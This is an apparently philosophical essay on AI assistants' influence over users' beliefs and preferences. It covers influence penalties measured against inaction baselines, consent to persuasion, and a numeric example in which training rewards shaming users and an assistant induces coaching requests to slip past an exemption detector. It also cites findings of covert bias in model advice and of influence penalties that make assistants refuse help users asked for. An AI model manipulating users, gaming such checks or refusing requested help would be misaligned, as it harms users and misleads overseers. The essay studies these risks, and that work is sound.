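This defence supports both sides of the dispute over assistants. A company can use it to justify building an assistant that encourages people who want to exercise, or to justify not wanting its product to contribute to anyone's change of religion. So Pedersen's argument doesn't show that an influence block is wrong. It does mean that the company must defend the block as its own decision about what to contribute to, rather than claim that it contributes nothing.

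### Do developers know enough?

An assistant's reply is like a cafeteria that someone is building from scratch, with no existing layout to leave in place. If the assistant answers the man's question about surgery, it has to mention something first, give some points more space than others, and leave out most of what is known. If it declines, it still has to say so in some way. Ivanković and Moles think their argument is strongest in such cases, because nobody can create an arrangement without causing its effects.

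But they apply it only to people who can predict those effects, and it isn't obvious who that would be. No one at the company reads the man's question before the assistant answers it. Ivanković and Moles allow that an official who isn't an expert can be in Carolyn's position if she employs experts whose knowledge she can use and whom she can give orders to. A company has research staff and can order changes to the assistant's training, so it meets the condition if its staff can predict what the options would do.

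An assistant has far more possible replies than a cafeteria has layouts, and nobody can predict the effects of them all. But a company choosing a general policy has fewer options. It might compare an assistant that argues when asked, one that summarises both sides and one that declines, and survey large numbers of users before and after. That could give it a fairly good idea of which policy leaves the most smokers wanting to quit. The prediction would be about users as a group, but so is Carolyn's, and a general policy applies to the whole group.

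It is uncertain whether any developer has reached this point, and the answer probably varies by subject. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that persuasive effectiveness varied substantially across studies, so a result about vaccines may be a poor guide to what happens when people ask about divorce. A developer may also not know which way its product leans. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes a test of six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The researchers forced each model to pick a side. When they then asked for help deciding, the advice covertly leaned towards that side, although the same models could argue for either side on request with almost no trace of this lean. A developer who reads this result learns something about which way the advice leans, but not how many users will follow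 it.

Predicting how one reply will affect one user is usually harder. Ivanković and Moles say that Carolyn would have to know the disgruntled customer's tastes and values intimately to predict his lunch. But an assistant may have months of conversations to draw on, and users sometimes say what they will do. If the man writes that he will book the operation tonight unless the assistant sees a problem with it, the effect of declining to comment is easy to foresee. Declining then looks a lot like James leaving the layout in place.

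Developers who don't know the effects of their options are closer to Bill. They can truthfully deny that they are steering anyone, but they are exposing a great many people to effects they haven't examined. Refusing to examine those effects doesn't solve this problem. A company that forbade its staff to study how replies change users' beliefs would remove the expert, but it would also lose its best chance of noticing that a fitness assistant was making people ill.

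Ignorance is an even worse defence for developers who use an influence penalty, because they have to estimate how users' preferences would develop if the assistant did nothing and under each thing it might do. That is the knowledge that gives Carolyn control. The penalty works only if these estimates are good, and if they are, the developers can foresee what happens to the users whose minds the system leaves unchanged and have to answer for it.

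### Is there a neutral reply?

Staying silent is the most obvious way to avoid influencing a user, but it can still affect what he decides. A man who is leaning towards surgery when the assistant says it can't advise him will go on leaning that way, and may become more inclined to have it if he assumes the assistant would have warned him of a serious danger. Another user might take the same refusal as a sign that the operation is too risky to discuss. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) makes the same point about politics, using the example of an international conflict, where a neutral stance often benefits the stronger nation.

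A balanced summary is useful, but someone has to decide what balance means. Suppose a patient is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy, and the evidence favours physiotherapy for his condition. Listing three points for each would misleadingly suggest that the evidence supports them equally. A summary that reflected the evidence would probably persuade him to try physiotherapy. He would be better informed, but the assistant would have influenced him.

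Some sources of bias are easier to remove. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, note that designers can sometimes make a choice architecture neutral, and give framing as an example. The assistant could tell the man that out of 100 patients, 90 are alive after five years and 10 are dead, so that he doesn't decide based on only one of the two framings.

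An assistant that tells a user "That sounds like a sensible decision" is endorsing the decision, though its agreement may look like deference because it seems to add no view of its own. The endorsement can easily leave the user surer than before, and experiments on agreeable assistants support this.

The assistant could also toss a coin to decide whether to argue for or against the operation. Nobody would then be steering the man in a chosen direction, which none of the other replies can guarantee. Across thousands of users, the effects might roughly cancel out, but he would hear only one side, and that could determine whether he has surgery. He asked for help with a medical decision, and he would be right to feel badly treated if he learned how the assistant had picked its side.

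*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI systems should ask questions that help people think, instead of nudging them towards particular options. Asking the man what he would do if the operation failed is still likely to make him more cautious, while asking what he would do with a healthy back may make him less so. But an assistant could ask what he hasn't yet found out from the surgeon, or suggest that he sleep on it. Both would affect his decision, but neither favours an option, and it is hard to see why anyone would object. Hausman and Welch make a similar exception for cooling-off periods, which counteract haste without pushing people towards a particular choice.

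So no reply is certain to leave the man's mind as it was. This matters less than it may seem, because people who ask for neutrality often want something other than a reply with no influence. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. They wanted it to leave decisions to people and to be impartial. An assistant can leave decisions to people by not pressing them, and it can at least come close to being impartial. Sunstein, who insists that choice architecture is inevitable, also thinks its designers can aspire to neutrality among religions, between men and women, and across political views.

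*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats a reply as neutral if both sides of an issue approve of it equally and as much as possible. Across 20 political issues, replies written to be balanced met this standard most often, and approval differed between the sides by less than 5 percent on average. The standard is practical enough for a company to hold its assistant to. But it measures whether people like a reply, and both sides might like one that made them all a little less certain.

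### Where the argument fails

The case of James depends on the claim that allowing an effect is about as bad as causing it. Ivanković and Moles say the difference becomes negligible when someone can reliably predict both outcomes and bring about either. Their main reason is that such a person is accountable either way. A manager who knows that the iron-enriched food will harm some customers must answer for the harm whether she put the food there or found it there.

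That seems right, but people can be accountable for two things that aren't equally bad. A lifeguard has to answer for ignoring a drowning swimmer, but most people would think it worse if he had held the swimmer under. It also helps defenders of a block that the man had views about surgery before he opened the app, whereas cafeteria customers can't choose a lunch until somebody has laid it out. Declining to answer leaves his views roughly as they were, while arguing with him changes them. Anyone who thinks that causing is worse than allowing has some reason to prefer an assistant that doesn't volunteer opinions. That reason is much weaker once he has asked for an opinion, because changing people's minds is mainly objectionable when they haven't agreed to it.

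Ivanković and Moles also play down the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a foreseen harm as intended. This is weak support because the experiments concern how people use the idea of intention and, as Ivanković and Moles acknowledge, people usually didn't treat foreseen benefits the same way. Ivanković and Moles also quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who says that once behavioural science shows how a setting affects choice, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". But a doctor can know that an honest prognosis will upset her patient without intending to upset him.

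With assistants, the difference has practical consequences. Suppose one company trains its assistant to explain medical evidence clearly, foreseeing that many users will decide against surgery, while another rewards its assistant each time a user decides against surgery. The two assistants might give the same replies at first. But if clear explanations stop dissuading some users, only the second assistant's training favours whatever does dissuade them, such as frightening them or leaving out the success rate. The example supports Hausman and Welch's argument that, even if all persuasion involves some shaping, trying to persuade people with facts and valid arguments differs greatly from trying to exploit their inattention. Ivanković and Moles could reply that the second assistant is worse because of what it ends up telling people, which is a complaint about content. But a company's aim is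 good evidence of what its assistant will end up telling people, and users are right to care about it.

Even if some influence is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that any influence is permitted. A cafeteria has to put its food in some order, but this doesn't make every order acceptable, and no leading version of the argument implies that it does. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015), Sunstein calls it pointless to object to nudging as such, but he does object to a default rule that would count voters as supporting the incumbent unless they said otherwise. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff add that even where no neutral arrangement exists, the direction of influence needs its own justification. Hansen and Jespersen's *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013) argues that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in citizens' lives, so opposition to nudging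 can't be dismissed outright. Similarly, a company that trains its assistant to keep people talking can't excuse the results by saying that every reply has some effect.

The argument also doesn't show that a block is pointless. Some noise is unavoidable in a city, but limits on noise still make sense. Defenders of a block can concede that it doesn't leave minds untouched and claim only that it reduces an assistant's influence. This will often be true, since a short refusal probably changes fewer minds than an hour of skilled argument, but it won't always be. Ivanković and Moles note that a designed setting needn't have stronger effects than the one it replaces, and that designers often propose nudges to weaken an existing influence. A refusal may affect the man who has promised to book his operation tonight more than a frank opinion would. A company needs a baseline to say which reply influences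 him less.

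## How a penalty on influence treats changes the user wants

A company needs a zero point to measure whether one reply influences a user less than another. The usual choice is the inaction baseline, the course the user's beliefs and preferences would take if the assistant did nothing. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model around this baseline, using cases like those of Alice and Bob. The model can be used to work out how various safeguards would treat a user who wants to change.

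### A decision process in which people change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the user wants and never changes.

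Carroll and colleagues let the user's reward function change. Their model includes the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she rates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. Because actions can change θ as well as the world, the user may rate an action badly today and highly next month. The model doesn't specify which rating counts, so designers have to choose an objective that does.

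Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. Conspiracy material puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one. Natural Bob rates being shown the material at −100 and being left alone at +10, while influenced Bob rates them at +100 and −100. Over three steps, the ratings total 30 if the system leaves him alone and 100 if it converts him. Natural Bob would want the system never to show him the material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob would want it always to do so, so no policy is best by both standards.

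Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. The user may still change under that policy, since people change their minds without any help. The model gives a probability for each sequence of cognitive states she might go through, and these probabilities together are her natural reward evolution. A policy π influences her if it leads to different probabilities:

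P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

This definition includes side effects. A system rewarded only for acting randomly would still influence users if its actions happened to change their preferences. The definition also includes changes the user asked for, changes produced by good arguments, and changes she is glad of. A tutor who gets a bored pupil interested in Portuguese influences him in the same sense as the system that converts Bob.

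The definition also depends on what the modeller includes in θ. When an assistant serves a user breakfast, she stops wanting breakfast, and current methods of learning preferences could record this as a change in her reward function. They could do the same when she learns a fact. Carroll and colleagues think such cases generally shouldn't count as changes of preference, but are very hard to tell apart from real ones. If developers can't tell them apart, a penalty on influence will also penalize the assistant for answering questions.

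### Three cautious objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, three of which use inaction as a reference point to keep influence in check.

The natural shifts objective rates each action by the preferences the user would probably have had at that moment if the system had done nothing. Bob would have stayed as he was, so every showing scores −100 and the system leaves him alone. But this objective still allows influence and can reward the wrong kind. In another example, a reader at first rates clickbait above proper news, but clickbait makes her disillusioned with the whole feed. The objective always uses the ratings she would have had if she had seen only news and never become disillusioned. Those ratings still put clickbait above news, so the policy that scores best is to serve clickbait forever.

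Constrained real-time reward adds up the user's ratings as she gives them, but allows only policies that leave her cognitive state developing exactly as it would if the system did nothing. Every showing changes Bob's cognitive state, so inaction is the only policy left. A system could still do things that don't affect the user's mind, such as backing up her files. An assistant that mostly answers questions can do few such things, because a useful answer usually changes a belief. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy in most of their examples.

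The third objective permits influence if it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the user whom the system could bring about rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. The system must choose a passing policy for which no other passing policy is better for one version without being worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think staying undecided is worst, so the system may talk Taylor into either. Inaction always passes, because it is as good as itself. In Bob's case nothing else passes, because his two versions disagree about every showing. Kanwal and Tran expect that this test would often lead to inaction in real situations.

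Of the three objectives, this one is the most promising for users who ask to change, because it can allow a change that they endorse both before and after. One drawback for autonomy is that it doesn't choose between cooking and teaching. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, so Taylor's career could depend on chance during training.

The other drawback is that the definition counts every version of the user that the system could bring about. Suppose a smoker asks for help to stop wanting cigarettes, and would be glad of the change afterwards. If the assistant is persuasive enough, it could also turn her into someone who loves smoking and resents any talk of quitting. Under the definition, the objection of that possible version of her is enough to rule out the help, even if the assistant would never change her in that way. A more persuasive assistant could bring about more versions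 who object, so it might have to refuse more requests.

Designers could instead try to remove the incentive for influence by having the system plan only a step or two ahead. Over two steps, converting Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. But clickbait earns reward immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead takes its later downsides into account. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system with a short horizon can't carry out any influence that takes longer, such as manipulating someone or teaching them a complex concept. A user who wants to understand statistics would therefore lose out.

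### What the model leaves out

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, while energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave this case the same mathematical structure and numbers as Bob's, so under all three cautious objectives the trainer does nothing. Many people would welcome the trainer but object to Bob's conspiracy feed, which suggests that designers may not be able to determine the right behaviour from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues don't assume that the trainer should nudge Diana, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

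Now suppose Diana installed the trainer herself and asked it to get her off the couch whenever she was tired. Most people would give her request some weight, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent it directly. Their reward functions rate what the system does, not changes from one reward function to another, so users can express a wish to be influenced only indirectly, by giving high ratings to actions that influence them. They suggest that reward functions could capture personal autonomy better if they rated such changes directly.

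The indirect method works in easy cases. If tired Diana rated the nudge she had asked for at +20, both versions of her would prefer it to inaction, and the test of unambiguous desirability would allow it. Constrained real-time reward would still forbid it, because it depends only on whether she changes. But people often ask for coaching because they know they will resist it later. Diana may stand by her request and still rate the nudge at −100 when it comes.

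Carroll and colleagues also admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. For a chatbot, it could mean refusing to answer, sending an empty reply or not existing, and these can affect a user differently. A refusal might worry a man who is considering surgery, whereas without the chatbot he might have asked his sister. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify some content face the same difficulty. Some compare an algorithm with a feed in reverse chronological order, and others with a different algorithm, random posts or no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues sensibly recommend extra caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define, but developers who want to penalise influence still need a way to calculate the penalty.

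### Earlier and later penalties

Two years before the general model, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty on simulated users of a recommender system. They listed some "safe shifts" in preferences and penalised departures from them. Ideally, the safe shifts would be those of people who knew all the available content and fully controlled how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers instead used the shifts of users who saw random items.

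Their training score had three equally weighted parts. One measured how much users engaged with the items they chose, given their preferences at the time. The others measured how much users would have engaged with the same items if they had kept their initial preferences, or if they had developed the preferences that a random feed produces. Without the last two parts, a system that planned ahead pushed users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable and engagement higher. Adding them cut engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised the sum of all three parts from 6.33 to 16.05.

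The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because training rewarded the penalised system for exactly that sum. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a system that planned ahead would gain from manipulating users. Still, the experiment suggests that a recommender can keep users near a baseline while holding much of their attention.

The researchers say less about changes that users want. They admit that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless policies. For instance, if a user asked her feed to get her interested in jazz, success would move her away from both her initial tastes and the tastes a random feed would give her. The researchers also warn that measuring only from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people's preferences as they are. Such a penalty could reward an assistant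 for talking users out of changes they were making on their own.

Kanwal and Tran replace the penalty with limits. At each step, they measure the gap between the user's expected preferences under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. One limit caps the gap at any single step, and the other, an influence budget, caps the sum of the gaps over time. Because the budget counts the gap at every step, a lasting change uses more of it than a temporary one, which is a drawback for a user who wants to quit smoking permanently.

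Comparing expected preferences also has the odd result of allowing influence that cancels out on average. If an assistant tossed a coin to decide whether to push a man towards surgery or away from it, with equal force either way, his expected preference might not change. The assistant would then use none of the budget, although the 2024 definition would count the push as influence.

Besides these limits, Kanwal and Tran require that the factual errors underlying a user's preferences not be expected to grow. This could stop a manipulator who lies without stopping an honest coach, but it would not stop someone who shames people with true remarks. They concede that measuring influence against a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when a person's existing course involves harm such as addiction, because protecting her agency may then require intervention. They leave open the choice of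 baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the budget.

Other recent work deals with information that such a penalty would need. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measures the direction and size of the shifts in people's beliefs after they read an AI system's answer. But the size of a shift doesn't reveal how it came about, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that understanding this is necessary to distinguish legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which AI systems should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which developers might want to ignore.

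### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. Some users ask an assistant to coach them until they enjoy exercise. If the assistant does nothing, such a user has a 0.1 chance of coming to enjoy it within three months, and with coaching the chance is 0.6. The shift is the difference, 0.5. Coaching earns 10 points in the assistant's training score. In other conversations, users haven't asked to change, but the assistant could produce the same shift by making them ashamed of their bodies. This manipulation earns 12 points, perhaps because ashamed users come back more often. Doing nothing earns 0. The developers then subtract a penalty of λ × shift, where λ is a number they choose.

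Coaching now scores 10 − 0.5λ, which is worse than doing nothing once λ exceeds 20. Manipulation scores 12 − 0.5λ, which is worse than doing nothing once λ exceeds 24. Every λ that stops manipulation therefore stops coaching too, and a λ between 20 and 24 stops only coaching. A limit on the shift doesn't help either, because a limit below 0.5 forbids both and any other limit allows both.

Whether manipulation or coaching stops first depends on how many points each earns per unit of shift. If manipulation earned only 8 points, a λ between 16 and 20 would stop it and spare coaching. Some evidence suggests that training can favour the wrong replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a test of a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit replies that could disempower users. The model sometimes scored such a reply above an available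 alternative without that risk. This makes it plausible that manipulation sometimes earns more than coaching, but the test doesn't establish how often, because disempowerment also includes making a value judgement for a user who has asked for one.

An obvious repair is to exempt the changes that users request. Suppose the developers add a detector that misses 10 percent of real requests and wrongly exempts 5 percent of manipulation. The penalty then applies to coaching in 10 percent of cases, so coaching's average score is 10 − 0.05λ, which stays above zero until λ reaches 200. Manipulation is penalised in 95 percent of cases and averages 12 − 0.475λ, which falls below zero when λ passes about 25.3. Any λ between about 25.3 and 200 therefore stops manipulation and keeps coaching. Some λ would separate the two even if the detector missed three quarters of real requests, provided it still wrongly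 exempted only 5 percent of manipulation.

The repair is less secure if the assistant can induce requests, for example by telling a user every day how miserable inactive people are until she asks for coaching. The detector may well accept such a request, whether or not anyone should respect it. Suppose the assistant can induce requests in 60 percent of manipulative cases and the detector makes no other error there. Manipulation then incurs the penalty in the remaining 40 percent and averages 12 − 0.2λ, so λ must exceed 60 to stop it. At 88 percent, λ would have to exceed 200, which would stop coaching as well. If the assistant could always induce a request, manipulation would never incur the penalty and no λ would stop it.

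Raising λ also makes induced requests more valuable to the assistant. At a λ of 60, an exemption saves it 30 points, far more than the 12 it earns from the manipulation. Training would then favour whatever behaviour gets users to ask for changes, and the share of induced requests would probably rise above 60 percent.

The example assumes the developers know all these probabilities, that a single number captures how much a user has changed, and that points for coaching and points for manipulation are comparable. It also assumes the assistant can't tell in advance which cases the detector will get wrong. If it could, it would manipulate the users the detector wrongly exempts, whatever the value of λ. With λ above 20, it would also refuse to coach the users whose requests the detector misses.

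None of this proves that real detectors have such error rates, or that any actual assistant induces requests. The problem with the original penalty depends less on the numbers, because a penalty based only on the size of a shift is the same for two equal shifts, even if only one of the users asked for the change.

### When the assistant replaces an adviser

So far, users have had a 0.1 chance of changing if the assistant did nothing, because they had no other help. Suppose instead that a health insurer replaces its human exercise advisers with the assistant, and that an adviser would have produced the change with probability 0.4. If the insurer measures influence from a baseline of 0.4, a neutral assistant that leaves the probability at 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.3λ.

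Coaching and manipulation both raise the probability to 0.6, which is now only 0.2 from the baseline. With λ at 30 and no exemption for requests, neutrality scores −9, coaching 4 and manipulation 6. Raising λ can't make neutrality the best of the three, because neutrality is the furthest from the baseline. To avoid the penalty altogether, the assistant would have to encourage users about as successfully as the advisers did.

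There is a case for this baseline, though it may look perverse. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If a school replaced a good tutor with software that never tried to interest pupils in anything, the pupils would lose something. Yet if influence were measured against inaction, the software would have none and incur no penalty.

In the insurer's case, however, the adviser baseline would also reward the assistant for urging exercise on people who never wanted an adviser. The insurer might well prefer that baseline, since healthier customers make fewer claims, but a customer who opened the app only to check her policy would probably prefer the other baseline.

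## Users who ask to be persuaded, coached or challenged

The insurer could ask its customers whether they want an adviser. A company can learn something from a request that it can't learn from any baseline, because the request comes from the person whose mind would change. But by making a request, a user authorises only certain kinds of influence, and in some cases very little.

### Three kinds of request

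A user who asks for coaching sets the goal and leaves the method to the assistant. A woman who writes "help me want to exercise" authorises plans, reminders, encouragement and probably a few tricks, such as promising a friend that she will turn up at the park. The assistant exceeds her request if it replaces her goal, say by turning a wish to enjoy running into a wish to be thin. It also exceeds her request if it changes her other attitudes along the way, for example if it motivates her by teaching her to despise people who don't run.

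A user who asks to be persuaded chooses the conclusion. Someone who writes "Convince me that taxes are good" is allowing the assistant to give a one-sided case, which would be a fault in most other answers. The assistant still shouldn't invent figures or go beyond the named conclusion, for example by recommending a political party. Many people who write such a request want to find out how good the case is and would be content to stay unconvinced. Others want to change their belief, such as a man who is losing friends because he believes the Earth is flat. Good arguments that failed to persuade him would leave him with the same problem, so his request is partly one for coaching.

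A user who asks for a challenge, for example by saying "Find what is wrong with my view", authorises objections, including unwelcome ones, but sets neither a goal nor a conclusion. This gives the assistant more discretion than it seems to, because its choice of objections could move a socialist towards anarchism or towards free markets without it arguing for either. If criticism works like the advice tested in *Advising or Convincing?*, someone who asks for a challenge is more exposed to a model's hidden bias than someone who asks for a one-sided argument. A fair challenge would draw objections from several perspectives and let the user pick a replacement view, or none.

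### What a valid request needs

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether people can consent to the influence of social robots, quotes a remark that consent turns a brawl into a boxing match. Consent can make influence acceptable in a similar way only if the user is capable of deciding, knows the aim and the method, and asks voluntarily. The influence must also stay within what the user requested, and the user must be able to stop it.

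In a hypothetical case, a company offers an assistant that changes one attitude of the customer's choice over six weeks of daily conversation. Owen signs up because he wants to stop envying his brother.

Owen may do so at three in the morning after a family wedding. *Attitudes About Informed Consent* (Blease, Arnott and colleagues, 2020) reports two discussions with ten trainee psychotherapists in Britain, who were unsure how to judge whether a client was capable of consenting. They worried about clients who were drunk, very distressed or simply "people pleasers". The trainees could at least see their clients, while Owen's assistant has only what he types. A check at registration wouldn't solve this. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who isn't vulnerable in January may be by March, after a divorce or a lost job, and that a person who is hard to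 mislead about facts may still be easy to draw into an attachment.

Owen also has to know what he is agreeing to. Blease and colleagues note that therapists now have to tell prospective patients what a treatment involves, how well it works, how long it takes and what unwanted effects are common. Envy may be what gets Owen to work early, so he might lose some ambition if he loses his envy. The company would have to tell him this plainly. Berzuk and colleagues mention a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ, and a phrase like "family attitude adjustment" could be just as misleading.

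His request isn't voluntary if his wife has threatened to leave unless he signs up, or if his employer requires it. The trainees thought it important to ask clients whether anyone was forcing them to come. Some felt coerced into therapy themselves because their course required it.

Owen's request covers only his envy, not his politics or his opinion of the company's premium plan. Keeping to that scope is harder when other businesses also want to influence users through the assistant. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators and tool providers among those who can shape an AI agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. Scope also applies to methods, so a client who agrees to hear the science of exercise hasn't agreed to let a coach shame her.

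Telling users that they can stop at any time doesn't ensure that they can. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which people doing menial tasks knew they could quit whenever they liked. When they tried to, a robot prodded them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. People react more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen, so a chatbot might keep fewer people from quitting. Even so, "cancel at any time" means little if the assistant may argue with the cancellation. Owen should also be able to change course without quitting, for instance if he decides halfway through that he wants to keep a little rivalry. *When History Overrides Intent* treats this ability to revise an earlier direction as part of users' control, and notes that having the final say over what an AI system produces doesn't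 guarantee control over what is done with it.

If the service works, it changes the person who consented to it. Suppose that by week four Owen no longer envies his brother, and the assistant suggests that he forgive an old debt, which he would have refused to do at the start. His consent to losing the envy still holds, even though the feelings that led him to ask are gone. But that consent doesn't cover the debt, and if he agrees to forgive it, he will be deciding after the service has changed how he thinks.

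Whether Owen's new consent counts depends on how the service changed him. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses Holt, who never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and society. Looking after the child focuses Holt's attention on what parenting involves, and Holt comes to value it. Pettigrew thinks that Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective. He contrasts Holt with a woman who became selfless because her family punished her for wanting anything for herself. If she offers a visitor an ornament, he shouldn't take it, even though she sincerely wants him to have it. Paying attention to something leaves people room to make up their own minds about it, whereas the threat of punishment leaves very little. So Owen's agreement about the debt deserves respect if he has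 spent four weeks thinking about his brother's life, but much less if he has learned that the assistant responds coldly whenever he complains.

Therapists face a milder version of this problem. *Sharing Clinical Notes in Psychotherapy* reports a view that patients can understand what therapy is only by taking part in it, and that many therapists therefore treat consent as a continuing process. If Owen were asked again every week, each consent would be better informed than the last but less independent of the service.

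### Methods that work only while unnoticed

Suppose the company's most effective technique is to mention the brother's troubles during conversations about other things until Owen starts to feel sorry for him. The technique stops working if Owen notices it.

It is hard to see how a user could give informed consent to influence they don't notice. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, observes that people can agree to a biopsy once they know what it involves, but that knowing about a deception usually defeats its purpose. Unnoticed influence raises the same difficulty even when it involves no false statement. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the philosopher Ben Colburn objects to changing people's preferences without their awareness because they then can't correctly understand why they have those preferences.

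*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) proposes a partial solution, called authorized deception, for studies that depend on participants' ignorance. Investigators tell participants in the consent form that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end, and that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the main risks and benefits accurate. Participants who object to being misled can decline. Martin and Katz, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the idea with experimentally induced pain and found that the warning didn't affect the size of the placebo effect. So at least one method that depends on ignorance seems to work even when people know they haven't been told everything.

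*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises some doubts about the proposal. Participants may become anxious or try to guess which part is false. People may also object to different parts of a study for ethical or religious reasons, and researchers can't always learn of these objections without discussing the details. Explaining the deception afterward doesn't repair the consent either because, as Um says, participants can then forgive the researchers but can no longer decline to take part.

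Owen could still authorise something like this, for example by agreeing to six weeks of unannounced influence on one subject, with no false statements and a full account afterwards. His agreement would be weaker than informed consent, and the plan would need a reviewer with no stake in the result, which rules out the company whose product is doing the persuading. The consequences may also last longer than in a pain experiment. If Owen learns that his sympathy came from a selection of sad anecdotes, he may stop regarding it as his own.

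Secrecy may be less necessary than it seems. Researchers now also test open-label placebos, which patients know to be inert, although doctors long assumed that placebos work only on patients who don't know what they are taking. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. It summarises two earlier meta-analyses that found moderate to large benefits in patients. Another found that open placebos did better than no treatment or a waiting list, but no better than the usual treatment. Since participants know which group they are in, some of the reported benefit may reflect disappointment among those who got nothing. But some results don't rely on self-report. *Justice for Placebo* describes a trial of 131 people on methadone in which those who also took an open placebo were more likely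 to stay in treatment.

Researchers usually give patients a short explanation with these pills. They say that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds automatically, that patients needn't feel positive about it and that they should take the pills regularly. Some evidence suggests that this explanation strengthens the effect. An assistant could likewise tell Owen that it will bring up his brother's difficulties and explain why that often helps. The company should at least try this before claiming that its method requires secrecy.

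Psychotherapists have had a similar worry. Different schools of therapy seem to work about equally well, perhaps because they share features such as a good relationship with the therapist and an expectation of getting better. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* discusses the claim that this gives therapy an "unwanted proximity" to placebos. In that case, patients might benefit less if they knew how therapy works. *Evidence-Based Practice and Psychological Treatments* argues that therapists should tell them anyway, and can probably find ways to do so without damaging the relationship. *How to Strengthen Patients' Meaning Response by an Ethical Informed Consent* suggests that a good explanation may even improve the outcome by making the therapist seem competent and raising patients' hopes. Professional codes now require informed consent, but several of the trainees whom Blease and colleagues interviewed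 were reluctant to describe their techniques, and some saw consent as a box to tick.

Motivational interviewing is a closer model for coaching. Counsellors use it with people who have mixed feelings about a change, such as drinking less. They ask questions that bring out the client's own reasons for changing, and spend more time on those than on her reasons against it. A client can know this in advance, and she supplies the arguments herself. But she may not notice which of her remarks the counsellor picks up, so an assistant that works this way should tell the user that it gives more attention to reasons for changing.

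People can sensibly agree to influence that doesn't go through their reasoning, provided they settle its aim and limits beforehand. In hypnotherapy, for example, the patient chooses the target, such as a fear of flying, and knows when the hypnotist is about to begin. He then lets suggestion work on him for an hour with less deliberation than usual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes hypnosis's reputed power to influence people without their knowledge as almost certainly exaggerated.

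### Four hard requests

A widow asks an assistant to help her believe in God because she would find it comforting to expect to see her husband again. She has chosen her conclusion for a reason other than its truth, and arguments may not persuade her of it. Blaise Pascal advised unbelievers in this position to behave like believers until belief followed. Pettigrew's point about attention supports a version of this advice. If she goes to services, reads scripture and talks to believers, she can still make up her own mind about what she finds. She would be much less able to do so if the assistant invented miracles or wrote to her in her husband's voice. The assistant could properly help her find a congregation and explain how believers answer her doubts. Her grief is a reason to go slowly, but it doesn't invalidate the request, since many people come to religion through a loss. If she later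 asks whether a particular argument is sound, the assistant should give her the same answer it would give anyone else, even if she loses some comfort.

Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner asks an assistant to talk her out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses nearly the reverse case. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave her abuser but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses manipulation to keep her to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy more than he undermines it, although it would have been better to do so without manipulation. The woman asking the assistant wants help against her own decision, and she may not be asking freely. Her partner may have told her to write, or may be reading the screen. Xu and colleagues warn that someone under coercion may state her decision firmly, and they want the system to avoid aiding the coercion and to keep her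 options visible.

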